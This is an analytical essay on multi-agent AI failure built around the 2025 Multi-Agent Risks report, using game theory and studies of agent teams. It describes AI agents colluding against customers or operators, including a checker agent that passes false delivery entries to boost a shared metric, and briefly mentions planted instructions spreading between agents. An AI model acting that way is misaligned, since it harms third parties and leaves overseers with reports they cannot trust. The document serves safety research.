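# Miscoordination, Conflict and Collusion: A Taxonomy of Multi-Agent AI Failure

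## The 2025 report and the game theory behind it

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that interact and adjust their behaviour to one another. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a goal by acting with some independence. It might book a flight, for example, where a plain chatbot would only describe how. Each agent acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Sometimes one principal runs the whole group, as a warehouse operator does with a fleet of robots. In other cases the agents serve different principals, whose wishes may clash, and nobody has designed the group as a whole.

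Groups of that mixed sort used to be rare, but companies are now building for them. In June 2026 Mastercard launched a service that lets AI agents complete transactions among themselves, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). A few months earlier, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had tested a small market of its own, described in *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then a separate agent with a $100 budget haggled for each of them without human intervention. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to swap the goods.

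Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which some employees had a weaker model without knowing it. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker one did. Yet the employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair. All the agents came from one developer and the traders were colleagues who had volunteered, so little can be concluded from how smoothly the trading went. Anthropic seems to be preparing for the harder case, in which its agents increasingly meet competitors' agents. It is writing negotiating norms for them, according to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, a French article that relays a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources.

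*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons to expect encounters between AI agents to become ordinary. Technical progress and publicity keep drawing in new users, including in finance and military planning. Agents that act and adapt without waiting for a human have an advantage over systems that must wait. And the more agents people deploy, the more often they will meet. Software is also cheap to copy, so a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of running instances.

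### Who wrote the report, and what they left out

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds and organises research on cooperation involving AI, published Hammond and colleagues' work as its first technical report. Its announcement, *New Report*, is dated 19 February 2025. Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, led the project and edited the text. The title page lists 44 authors in five groups, ordered roughly by how much they contributed: Hammond, then six organisers, twelve major contributors, twelve minor contributors and thirteen advisers. Several worked at Google DeepMind, and others at Anthropic, Meta and many universities.

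The list is impressive, but according to a note beneath it, "authorship does not entail endorsement of all claims in the report". Many of the advisers gave guidance on only two or three sections. The 44 names are therefore good evidence that specialists took the subject seriously, but not that they agreed on any particular claim.

The 2025 report sorts bad outcomes into three failure modes. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fall short of the best result they could reach together. Conflict happens when agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for one of them and no worse for the others. Collusion is cooperation that people did not want, usually at a third party's expense. The report also lists seven risk factors, the mechanisms by which a failure can arise: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising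 dynamics, trouble with commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group showing goals or abilities that no member has) and multi-agent security. Most of the thirteen case studies describe historical events or other people's research. The three new experiments are small and tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, both already old by 2025.

Hammond and colleagues leave out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. This excludes alignment, which they understand as the problem of making an individual system act according to its principal's values and preferences. They consider alignment important and unsolved, but argue that solving it would not be enough, because capable agents that each serve their principal faithfully can still cause a disaster through their interactions.

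The test can be hard to apply. An agent that obeys a malicious instruction on a web page will probably obey the same instruction in a message from another agent, and it is not obvious how to classify that failure.

Hammond and colleagues also concede that they "almost entirely neglect" the benefits of multi-agent systems, such as helping people cooperate and staying robust when one component fails. They acknowledge that they write mainly from a technical perspective. Because the report catalogues ways multi-agent systems can go wrong, it is not a basis for judging whether they are a good idea on balance.

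### Where the ideas came from

Much of the vocabulary goes back to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which proposed a field devoted to helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It organised the field around four things that make cooperation possible: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms or legal systems. According to a summary of the same title from GovAI, the research centre where Allan Dafoe worked, the paper inspired the foundation's work.

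Dafoe and colleagues had already set alignment mostly aside. They called it a "vertical" problem, between a machine and the human it serves, who is clearly the principal. They focused on "horizontal" problems among several principals whose preferences all count, and they took those preferences as given.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) has a narrower and darker focus. Jesse Clifton, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, wanted to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation among AI systems powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He meant destructive conflict, coercion, and situations in which individually sensible choices destroy value over long periods. He expected failed bargaining to cause greater losses as the parties became more powerful. Clifton later co-led the 2025 report's section on conflict, and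 three of Dafoe's co-authors (Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and Kate Larson) are also listed on the report's title page.

The project began in 2023 with discussions between the foundation's researchers and members of what was then the UK's AI Safety Taskforce. A hackathon that year supplied some of the case studies. The scheme was nearly final by December, when Hammond (2023) presented it in a short workshop talk, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. The talk already included miscoordination and collusion, but it used "cooperation failures" for much of what became conflict. It also listed an eighth risk factor, issues with training data. The published version drops this as a separate factor and covers the bad habits that agents pick up from human data under selection pressures. The report describes its seven factors as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

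Hammond and colleagues say that they differ from the earlier agendas in covering unwanted cooperation, and in describing concrete mechanisms of failure rather than the capabilities needed to avoid it. They also draw on the study of complex systems and on security, and name David Manheim's 2019 classification of multi-agent failures as the work most similar to theirs. Their claim about unwanted cooperation needs a small correction, because Dafoe and colleagues had a short section on collusion, where they warned that pricing algorithms might raise the risk of collusion between firms even without explicit communication. But they treated collusion as a possible side effect of their own programme succeeding, while in the 2025 scheme it is one of the three main headings and researchers are meant to look for it.

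### Payoffs, equilibria and the Pareto frontier

The report defines the failure modes using a small amount of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number representing how much a player values the result. A perfectly aligned agent has the same payoffs as its principal.

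The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which political scientists have often used to model arms races. The payoffs below are Clifton's. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A disarms | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| A arms | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B disarms, A gets −1 by disarming and 0 by arming. If B arms, A gets −3 by disarming and −2 by arming. Arming is better for A in both cases. The same is true for B, so both countries arm. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

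Mutual arming is also a bad outcome, since both countries would prefer mutual disarmament, the top left cell, where each gets −1 instead of −2. Mutual arming is therefore not on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes that cannot be improved for one party without making another worse off. The other three cells are on the frontier, including the one where A disarms alone and gets −3, because any change that helps A there would hurt B. An outcome on the frontier can therefore be grossly unfair.

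The same table gives the simplest argument that alignment is not enough. If each country hands its decision to an AI agent that serves it perfectly, and the agents choose independently and only once, the result is −2, −2, the only outcome in the table that is worse for both countries than another one. An engineer who inspected either agent on its own would find nothing wrong with it.

### Common interest, constant sums and everything between

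How much room there is for trouble depends on how far the players' payoffs line up. In a common-interest setting all players rank the outcomes identically. Take two drivers who approach each other on an empty road, where each only wants to avoid a crash:

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two outcomes in which both drivers pick the same side are Nash equilibria and lie on the Pareto frontier. Neither driver has any reason to cheat, so they can fail only by picking different sides. Two agents who both want a prize that only one can win do not share an objective in this sense, because their interests are opposed. Hammond and colleagues contrast them with team-mates who win or lose together. Human team-mates rarely share an objective completely, since each may also care about who scores, but a developer can give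 ten software agents exactly the same goal.

At the other extreme is the constant-sum setting, in which one player's gain is always matched by the others' loss. A penalty kick will do as an illustration, if one pretends that the goalkeeper saves every shot on the side he dives to:

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots left | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Kicker shoots right | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

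The payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so every cell is on the Pareto frontier and there are no joint gains to lose. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would do better by switching. In equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal probability, and each averages 0. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees a player at least the equilibrium payoff on average, so a kicker who randomises evenly averages 0 whatever the keeper does. The drivers have no such guarantee, because whether keeping left works depends entirely on the other car.

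Mixed-motive settings lie between the extremes: the players' goals overlap but are not identical. The Prisoner's Dilemma is one. Clifton gives two more. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each would like the other to swerve:

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A drives on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The game has two equilibria in which one driver always swerves and the other never does, and the players disagree about which is better. In a third, both choose at random. With these numbers, each swerves nine times in ten, so they crash about once in a hundred meetings even if neither makes a reasoning error. Each averages −0.1, whereas both would get 0 if they always swerved.

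In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can settle for a hare:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A hunts hare | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The top left and bottom right cells are both equilibria, and both hunters like the top left best. Hunting the stag is the better choice only if a hunter thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. This is still a mixed-motive game because the hunters rank the remaining cells differently.

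Clifton separates these cases using two quantities, greed and fear. Greed is what a player gains by defecting on a partner who cooperates. Fear is what a player saves by defecting rather than cooperating when the partner defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, both equal 1. In Chicken, greed is 1 and fear is −9, so the only obstacle to cooperation is temptation. In the Stag Hunt, greed is −1 and fear is 1, so the obstacle is mistrust. The remedies should therefore differ. A reliable promise to cooperate from the partner is enough to secure cooperation in the Stag Hunt, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it makes defecting more profitable.

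The folding bike in Anthropic's market is an ordinary mixed-motive case. Between the least the seller would take and the most the buyer would pay, every extra dollar for one is a dollar lost to the other, so that part of the bargain is constant-sum. Any agreed price in that range, whether $38 or $65, is on the Pareto frontier. But if the two agents haggle so hard that the sale falls through, both principals lose, and the outcome is off the frontier.

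Most situations are like this. Dafoe and colleagues cite a standard classification of two-player, two-action games by how each player ranks the outcomes. It yields 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure opposition is rarer still with three players, since two of them can usually gain by cooperating against the third. AI research had nevertheless won much of its fame on chess, go and two-player poker, which are purely competitive. In a rough keyword count, Dafoe and colleagues found that 10 to 15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on purely conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics.

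Payoff tables assume that the players know the payoffs, choose well and move only once. But Clifton points out that states on the brink of war hide their strength and negotiate over long periods, and that AI systems, or the humans who operate them, may not behave rationally. Hammond and colleagues accept the same limit. They rely on the risk factors for failures that come from agents being incompetent or easy to attack, whatever their goals.

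## Two questions that sort a failure

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by comparing what people want from a group of agents with what the agents are pursuing. People may want the agents to cooperate, as in a team game or the upkeep of a shared fishery, or to compete, as in a market or in adversarial training, where developers have one system attack another to make the target more robust. The agents' goals can be the same (a common-interest setting), overlapping (mixed-motive) or opposed (constant-sum).

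| | Same goal | Overlapping goals | Opposed goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents should cooperate | Miscoordination | Conflict | (empty) |
| Agents should compete | Collusion | Collusion | Collusion |

In the upper row the agents cooperated too little, and in the lower row too much.

The top right cell is empty by definition, since agents with opposed goals have no joint gains to miss. Few real cases would belong there anyway. Even a war over a province is a mixed-motive case, because both sides lose lives and equipment by fighting. Both would be better off with a settlement that gave each side roughly the land it could expect to win.

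In the bottom right cell, two agents with strictly opposed goals cannot both gain by colluding. Collusion therefore takes at least three agents, two of which work together against another. If two agents collude even though their developers set them against each other, their real goals are not as opposed as the developers intended.

### Two delivery vans

An invented example shows why each answer matters. Two delivery companies, A and B, work in a town with a river through it. Each has an AI agent that plans the route of one van. The bridge takes 10 minutes if only one van uses it, but if both do, they jam and take 30 minutes each. The ring road always takes 20 minutes. The table lists A's time in minutes, then B's, so lower numbers are better.

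| | B takes the bridge | B takes the ring road |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the bridge | 30, 30 | 10, 20 |
| A takes the ring road | 20, 10 | 20, 20 |

Suppose the town wants the companies to cooperate to keep traffic moving, and only the agents' goals change.

If the companies pool their deliveries and tell both agents to minimise the total time, the best result is 30 minutes, with one van on each route. There are two ways to get it, so agents that cannot talk may both pick the bridge or both pick the ring road, which is miscoordination. Agents with the same goal have a single best score, so we can also measure how badly they did. Both taking the bridge wastes 30 minutes, and both taking the ring road wastes 10.

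If each agent instead minimises only its own van's travel time, their goals still overlap, since a jam delays both vans, but each van is fastest with the bridge to itself. If both vans end up on the bridge, their travel times are the same as before, but the failure is now a conflict. In one equilibrium, each agent chooses its route at random with even odds. Each van then averages 20 minutes, and they jam on one morning in four. If they took turns on the bridge, each would average 15 minutes.

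Finally, suppose each agent cares only about beating the other van, and its score is its lead in minutes. Each agent now does better by taking the bridge, whatever the other does, so both vans sit in the jam every morning and both agents score zero. By the agents' own scores nothing has gone wrong, because neither could score higher without the other scoring lower. If the companies care about travel time, they would disagree. But then they gave their agents the wrong goal, which is a failure of alignment and so outside the scheme.

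The same outcome can be a success or a failure depending on what people want, even if the agents' goals don't change. Suppose each agent works for its own company's profit, and they settle on dividing the town, with A's van serving the east bank and B's the west. If a flood has closed the ring road and the council has asked the companies to share out the work, this is a success. In an ordinary month, the town wants both companies to compete for customers on both banks. The same division is then collusion, because it leaves each household with one carrier, which can raise its prices.

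The agents did the same thing for the same reason both times. An engineer with complete records of their behaviour could not tell the success from the failure without knowing what the town wanted.

### Three words with unusual meanings

Two copies of one model, each told to "minimise your van's minutes", have different goals because "your" refers to a different van in each copy. If one van must take 10 minutes and the other 20, each copy prefers the outcome in which its own van takes 10. Their goals are symmetric, like those of two rivals for one prize, but would be identical if both were told to minimise the total minutes. A developer can easily miss this difference when deploying many copies of one agent for many customers.

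Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" much more broadly than in ordinary speech, to mean any mixed-motive outcome that is not on the Pareto frontier. That includes wars and lawsuits, but also the depletion of a shared natural resource and a race to the bottom in legislation. It is a conflict when both vans take the ring road and leave the bridge empty, even if there is no quarrel. It is not a conflict when A's van always gets the bridge and B's never does, which is an objection to the Pareto test itself. They chose "conflict" over "cooperation failure" because they wanted a word that would not also cover miscoordination.

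Collusion usually means secretive cooperation among parties who would otherwise compete, at somebody else's expense. Hammond and colleagues use the term more broadly. They doubt that simple systems such as trading algorithms can be said to intend to collude, and they include agents that never had a reason to compete. Suppose company A runs a second agent to check the route planner's delivery records for false entries, and rewards both agents for a high rate of on-time deliveries. Both agents then score best if the checker lets false entries through. Unlike rival firms that fix prices, these agents have no temptation to undercut each other. They cooperate because they share a goal that nobody wanted them to pursue together. The report calls such agents "jointly *misaligned*".

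### Failure modes and risk factors

Calling the jam on the bridge a conflict does not explain how it happened. Hammond and colleagues use risk factors to explain that, and these are largely independent of the agents' incentives and of what people want from the agents.

| Risk factor | Definition |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that matter to a joint decision and others do not. |
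| Network effects | Small changes to the agents in a network, or to the links between them, greatly change how the whole group behaves. |
| Selection pressures | Training, and people's choices about which agents to keep using, favour undesirable behaviour. |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops and become unpredictable. |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make promises that others believe, and so miss joint gains. |
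| Emergent agency | A group of agents has goals or abilities that no member has. |
| Multi-agent security | Interaction among many agents creates new methods of attack and new weak points. |

The same factor can cause different failures. Private information, for example, can cause miscoordination when agents share a goal and conflict when their goals differ. Suppose each routing agent knows how urgent its own parcels are but not how urgent the other's are. If the agents share a goal, they will report honestly and give the bridge to the more urgent van, so they fail only when they lack the time or the means to communicate. If each works for its own company, both have a reason to claim urgency and neither has a reason to believe the other, so both vans may drive onto the bridge.

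Factors can also combine in a single failure. In the report's example, an information asymmetry starts a conflict, destabilising dynamics escalate it, and a lack of trust keeps the parties from ending it.

Some failures have little to do with goals, as when an agent misreads a figure and passes the mistake down a chain of other agents, or an attacker plants an instruction that spreads from one agent to the next. Asking whether the agents' goals overlap does not help classify these failures, because they did not result from agents competently pursuing any goal. They come under the risk factors instead. A risk factor can therefore be either the cause of one of the three failures or the only label a failure gets, as with the 2010 flash crash in the US stock market.

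Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, separate causes from failures more sharply. Their framework, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines a risk factor as a condition of a deployment that makes failure more likely, and a failure mode as a specific way the system goes wrong. An organisation can have several risk factors and still deploy successfully. Errors that pass from agent to agent are a failure mode. One risk factor for them is building the agents on the same model, because the agents then share its blind spots and are worse at catching each other's mistakes.

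Reid and colleagues group failures by who governs the agents: a single organisation, several organisations under shared rules, or no central authority. They treat mixed motives as one risk factor among many. Their scheme suits a company deciding what it can control, and it properly accounts for failures caused by incompetence. But their list of failure modes is selective, as they acknowledge. The grid at least lets one check every combination of goals and wishes and see that only one is empty.

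### What greater capability should change

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems become more capable, although it may remain a risk in the near term. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse. They make this comparison in a sentence and a footnote and do not test it there, so for now it depends on the argument for it.

If agents share a goal and can talk, one can announce its plan and the rest can follow. The announcer gains nothing by lying, and the others gain nothing by deviating. When the two companies pool their deliveries, for example, A's agent only needs to say that it is taking the bridge. Better communication and better prediction of other agents' actions should therefore prevent most miscoordination. The remaining failures will come from situations in which agents have no time to talk, or in which talking would use too many resources or reveal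 private data.

When each agent minimises its own van's minutes, that same message becomes a claim on the better route, and B's agent can send it too. Greater skill may only make both agents better at insisting, or it might help them agree to take turns and check that the other does so. Hammond and colleagues accept that AI systems could settle some conflicts by searching more widely for compromises, monitoring agreements or mediating, which is presumably why they write that conflict "may" worsen.

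The case is stronger for collusion because it is a kind of cooperation, so the skills that fix miscoordination also make collusion easier. Only an equal improvement in the people and systems monitoring the agents would offset this.

*Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, makes a similar argument in stronger terms. It classes miscoordination as a "proper failure", in which agents do not reach their objectives, and says engineers can reduce it with communication standards and better error handling. It argues that conflict and collusion follow directly from the nature of agents that maximise their own utility, and that under certain conditions such agents will "inevitably" drift into misaligned behaviour, whatever their safety training.

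"Inevitably" is too strong, at least for conflict. The van game has two more equilibria, in which one van always takes the bridge and the other always takes the ring road. The agents are just as selfish in these equilibria, but they never jam. Whether selfish agents end up in conflict can depend on which equilibrium they reach, and a rule such as "A on even days, B on odd days" can decide that without changing anyone's goals.

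### Who decides what is wanted

The grid depends on what people want the agents to do, and people disagree. Hammond and colleagues write of settings where "we" do not want agents to cooperate, without saying who "we" are. When the routing agents divide the town between them, both companies are pleased and their customers pay more. Hammond and colleagues must mean to count more than the principals' wishes, because markets are their standard example of collusion between agents with mixed motives. If only the principals' wishes counted, neither dividing the town nor price-fixing would be collusion.

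One alternative is to judge conduct by agreed rules. For Reid and colleagues, algorithmic collusion happens when agents coordinate in a way that serves their individual goals but breaks the rules of a shared governance agreement. They point out that the companies deploying the agents typically benefit, while consumers bear the cost. The advantage of this approach is that an investigator can check conduct against a written rule. But sellers who run the marketplace can leave out a ban on collusion, and an open environment may have no governance agreement.

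Failures could also be sorted by whether they break the law. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, separates three kinds of bad behaviour by AI agents. Deviant behaviour departs from technical, social or normative expectations, unlawful behaviour breaks a codified rule, and criminal behaviour falls under criminal law. His example of mere deviance is two agents that collude to distort prices in an online marketplace without doing anything explicitly illegal, so a legal test would miss them. Hammond and colleagues also worry that existing legislation may not yet apply to collusion between AI systems.

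Cooperation can also be unwanted and harmless. Suppose both companies forbid their agents to share information, and one agent warns the other about ice on the bridge. The principals did not want that, but the drivers surely would. The difficulty of telling harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation is called the "boundary problem". *Institutional AI* (2026), a separate paper on language models colluding in markets that shares its main title with the governance proposal above, lists this problem among the open challenges in a taxonomy by Idowu and colleagues.

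None of these standards works everywhere, so the practical course is to name the party each time, as in "collusion against customers" or "collusion against the operator". Two people can then agree on what the agents did and see that they disagree only about whose wishes should count.

### How alike the goals must be

The border between miscoordination and conflict is also unclear. Hammond and colleagues first describe the relevant goals as "exactly the same" and later as "(approximately) the same". They say two self-driving cars with different owners on the same road can count as having a common goal, because a collision would harm both far more than either could gain from risky overtaking. Elsewhere they mention "miscoordination in mixed-motive settings", which should be impossible under the strict definitions.

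Suppose each agent minimises its own van's minutes plus nine-tenths of the other van's. A's agent then scores 28 if its van gets the bridge, 29 if B's does, 38 if both take the ring road, and 57 if they jam (lower is better). Who gets the bridge makes little difference to its score, but a jam is much worse. Strictly, a jam would be a conflict because the agents' goals differ. If the goals need only be "approximately the same", it would be miscoordination. The report gives no threshold. The label matters because the report predicts that miscoordination should fade as agents become more capable, while conflict may not.

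Whether either agent could gain by misleading its partner is a better test of common interest than comparing the shared loss with the private gain, as in the example of the cars. If either could gain this way, announcing a plan and following it is no longer a fully reliable remedy, even when the possible gain is a single minute. In the game of Chicken described earlier, each driver loses 10 in a crash and gains only 1 by winning, yet few people would call it a common-interest game. Making the crash ten times worse would not make the drivers' goals any more alike, and it would give a driver who had visibly thrown away the steering wheel even more power over the other.

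Other writers classify failures differently. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) applies all three terms to agents that negotiate over creative works. It uses "miscoordination" for cases where individually rational agents reach a collectively poor result, which would usually be conflict in the 2025 scheme. Reid and colleagues classify a failure by what went wrong between the agents. If two companies' agents attach different meanings to a field labelled "deadline", that is miscoordination, even when the companies are rivals. If the agents understood each other and the failure came from their principals' differing interests, it is a strategic failure.

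That line is easier to defend than "approximately the same" because nobody has to measure how similar two goals are. But an investigator must still find out why the agents failed, and Reid and colleagues point out that each organisation's logs stay within that organisation by default.

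## Miscoordination: same goal, incompatible actions

Miscoordination can be measured as a shortfall, which is the highest shared payoff that any combination of actions can produce minus the average payoff from the agents' actual strategies.

### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a small game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. They score 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers look alike, so each player can only pick at random, and the pair's expected score is 0.1.

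If one of the ten levers gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1, the best joint result is still 1, but strangers cannot agree on which of the other nine levers to pull.

| How the players choose | Chance of a match | Expected payoff | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree beforehand on a full-paying lever | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Both pull the 0.9 lever | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Each settles alone on a full-paying lever | 1/9 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

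The strangers should therefore both pull the lever with the lower payoff, 0.9. That is still 0.1 below the best possible payoff, so they miscoordinate slightly under the strict definition. The fairer benchmark for the players is 0.9, since they had no chance to agree on anything, but whoever paired them up without a way to talk should be judged against 1.

Self-play, a common training method, leads agents to the worst row of the table. An agent learns by playing with itself, so both sides of the game change together. One training run might settle on lever 4 and earn a full point every time, while another, starting from different random numbers, might settle on lever 7. Each agent looks perfect to its developers, but the two score nothing when paired. When Hu and colleagues tested this, self-play agents earned 1.0 in training and failed completely with separately trained partners. Self-play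 agents never settle on the 0.9 lever, because an agent that can coordinate with itself can earn 1 with another lever.

Hu and colleagues call the general problem zero-shot coordination. The agents know the game and build their strategies separately, then play together once with no chance to adapt. The designers make the real decision when they choose a learning method without knowing whose agents theirs will meet. Their example is self-driving cars from different firms, which meet in new traffic situations every day.

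Their solution, other-play, modifies self-play by training the agent with a partner that uses the same strategy under a random relabelling of the game. The agent maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where J is the expected payoff, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. An agent that always pulls lever 4 now meets a partner whose "lever 4" could be any of the nine, so it earns 0.11 on average. The odd lever pays a different amount, so no relabelling can swap it with another. An agent that pulls it earns 0.9, so training moves towards that choice. If one designer uses other-play, the other cannot do better with a different method.

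*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) pointed out that the proof of other-play's optimality was informal, and defined the problem rigorously enough to compare other-play with rival methods. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) later extended other-play.

People rely on shared associations to coordinate. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both go to a famous landmark because each expects the other to think of it. Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude such associations from the lever game. Language models probably share many of them because they learn from much of the same text, so the game may make coordination look harder for them than it is.

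Miscoordination also occurs in more complex games such as Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on a limited number of hints from their partner. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with a strong self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 with the partners they had trained with, but 2.52 with one another. In one case, an agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Other-play, which shuffled the colours during training, raised the average score between separately trained agents to 15.32 and barely changed the score with familiar partners. Adding a training task in which agents predicted whether a card was playable raised the score between separately trained agents to 22.07.

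Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each kind of agent, averaging 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The trial was small, and Hu and colleagues call it preliminary. The method also needs someone to specify which relabellings leave the game unchanged, and agents can still develop private codes that work despite the relabelling. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

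### Three sources of trouble

Hammond and colleagues list three ways in which agents with a shared goal can fail to coordinate. One is incompatible strategies, as in the lever and Hanabi examples, where each agent plays well by its own convention but the conventions clash. The problem gets worse when each agent sees only part of the situation.

Agents could avoid clashes by learning together, but learning is harder in a group because it is unclear whose action caused a good or bad result. Machine learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. In the earlier delivery example, both agents try to minimise the two vans' total travel time. On Monday both take the bridge and the total is 60 minutes. On Tuesday both try the ring road and the total is 40. Each agent sees a gain of 20 minutes after its own switch and concludes that it should stay on the ring road. But if only one had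 switched, the total would have been 30, so the other switch added 10 minutes. Neither agent can tell this from the shared total.

Finally, agents may have little or no shared experience to learn from. They then need another way to exchange information, such as a message or a signal both can see, like a traffic light.

### Two driving codes

Hammond and colleagues' own experiment on miscoordination combines conflicting conventions with a lack of shared experience. Two cars are on a two-lane road when an ambulance comes up from behind. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, which they took to require yielding to the right, and another on Indian rules, which they took to require yielding to the left. GPT-4 wrote the training examples and people reviewed them. In each simulation, GPT-4 Vision described the scene and each driving model replied with an action such as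 "move to right lane". A run counted as a failure if the cars' moves conflicted and blocked the ambulance.

The tuned pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while a pair of ordinary GPT-3.5 models failed in 2 of 40 (5%). The gap is too large to be due to chance, and it shows that two models can each follow a sensible rule and still block the road together.

The experiment does not show how often this would happen in practice. The researchers deliberately tuned the models on opposite conventions, so the 77.5% mostly measures how reliably the models followed their tuning. They did not report a test of two models tuned on the *same* rules. Without it, we can't tell how much of the failure came from opposite conventions and how much from fine-tuning that made the models worse drivers in general. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the setup has no complex sensors or continuous control.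 GPT-3.5 is also an old model, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

The two untuned agents were copies of one model, which probably made it easy for them to choose compatible moves. A developer can get much of the coordination they want by using the same model for every agent, but the agents will then share the same blind spots.

### Teams of language models

Hammond and colleagues think agents are most likely to share a goal when one principal deploys several of them on the same task. The principal might do this because the work has to happen in several places at once, because it is too complex for one agent, or so that a spare agent can take over if another fails. Companies already build such teams from language models, and *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) documents in detail how they fail.

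Six experts read about 150 traces, or complete logs of an agent team's work, from five systems, averaging over 15,000 lines each. They started without a fixed list of failures and added categories until new traces stopped producing new ones. In each of three rounds, three of the experts labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. High agreement is not surprising, since these annotators had spent hours settling the definitions together. A further round on two systems not used to build the scheme gave 0.79, which is more reassuring.

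OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full set of 1,642 traces from seven systems. Its kappa with the experts was 0.77. On the test set, it missed about a quarter of the experts' labels, and about a sixth of the labels it gave were not among theirs. The systems' failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, but they were measured on different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The table gives each failure's share of all the failures found.

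| Category | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Stepping outside the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32%) | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4% |
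| | Guessing instead of asking | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Task verification (24%) | Checking the result incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

The share of each failure type depends on the sample. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes figures from a set of just over 200 traces, in which failures between agents made up 37%. It also argues that the scheme focuses on design mistakes, such as ambiguous prompts, and so covers only some of the ways a deployed system fails.

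Much of this table is not miscoordination in the sense of the lever game. The largest item under "inter-agent misalignment" is an agent taking a different action from the one its reasoning led to, which can also happen when an agent works alone. The failures that most clearly need two agents are guessing instead of asking, restarting the conversation, ignoring input and withholding information. Together they make up about 12%. This strict count may be too low, since a team can also repeat steps because no agent knows what the others have done. But most of the remaining failures are what *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls "failing incompetently", and Hammond and colleagues would put them under their risk factors.

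Cemri and colleagues found that agents rarely withheld information, but when they did, the run almost always failed. Poor checking, by contrast, was also common in successful runs. In one trace, an agent in charge of a phone app did not tell its supervisor what format the username needed. The supervisor did not ask, and the login failed repeatedly.

Agents can also fail by agreeing too readily. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a group that dropped a correct minority view under pressure to reach consensus, and another that converged on a midpoint. Cemri and colleagues' scheme covers the first failure but has no clear category for the second. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failed run because the causes interact. It studied only runs that ended in a wrong answer,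 so it can't show how often the same behaviors do no harm.

### Teams against single agents

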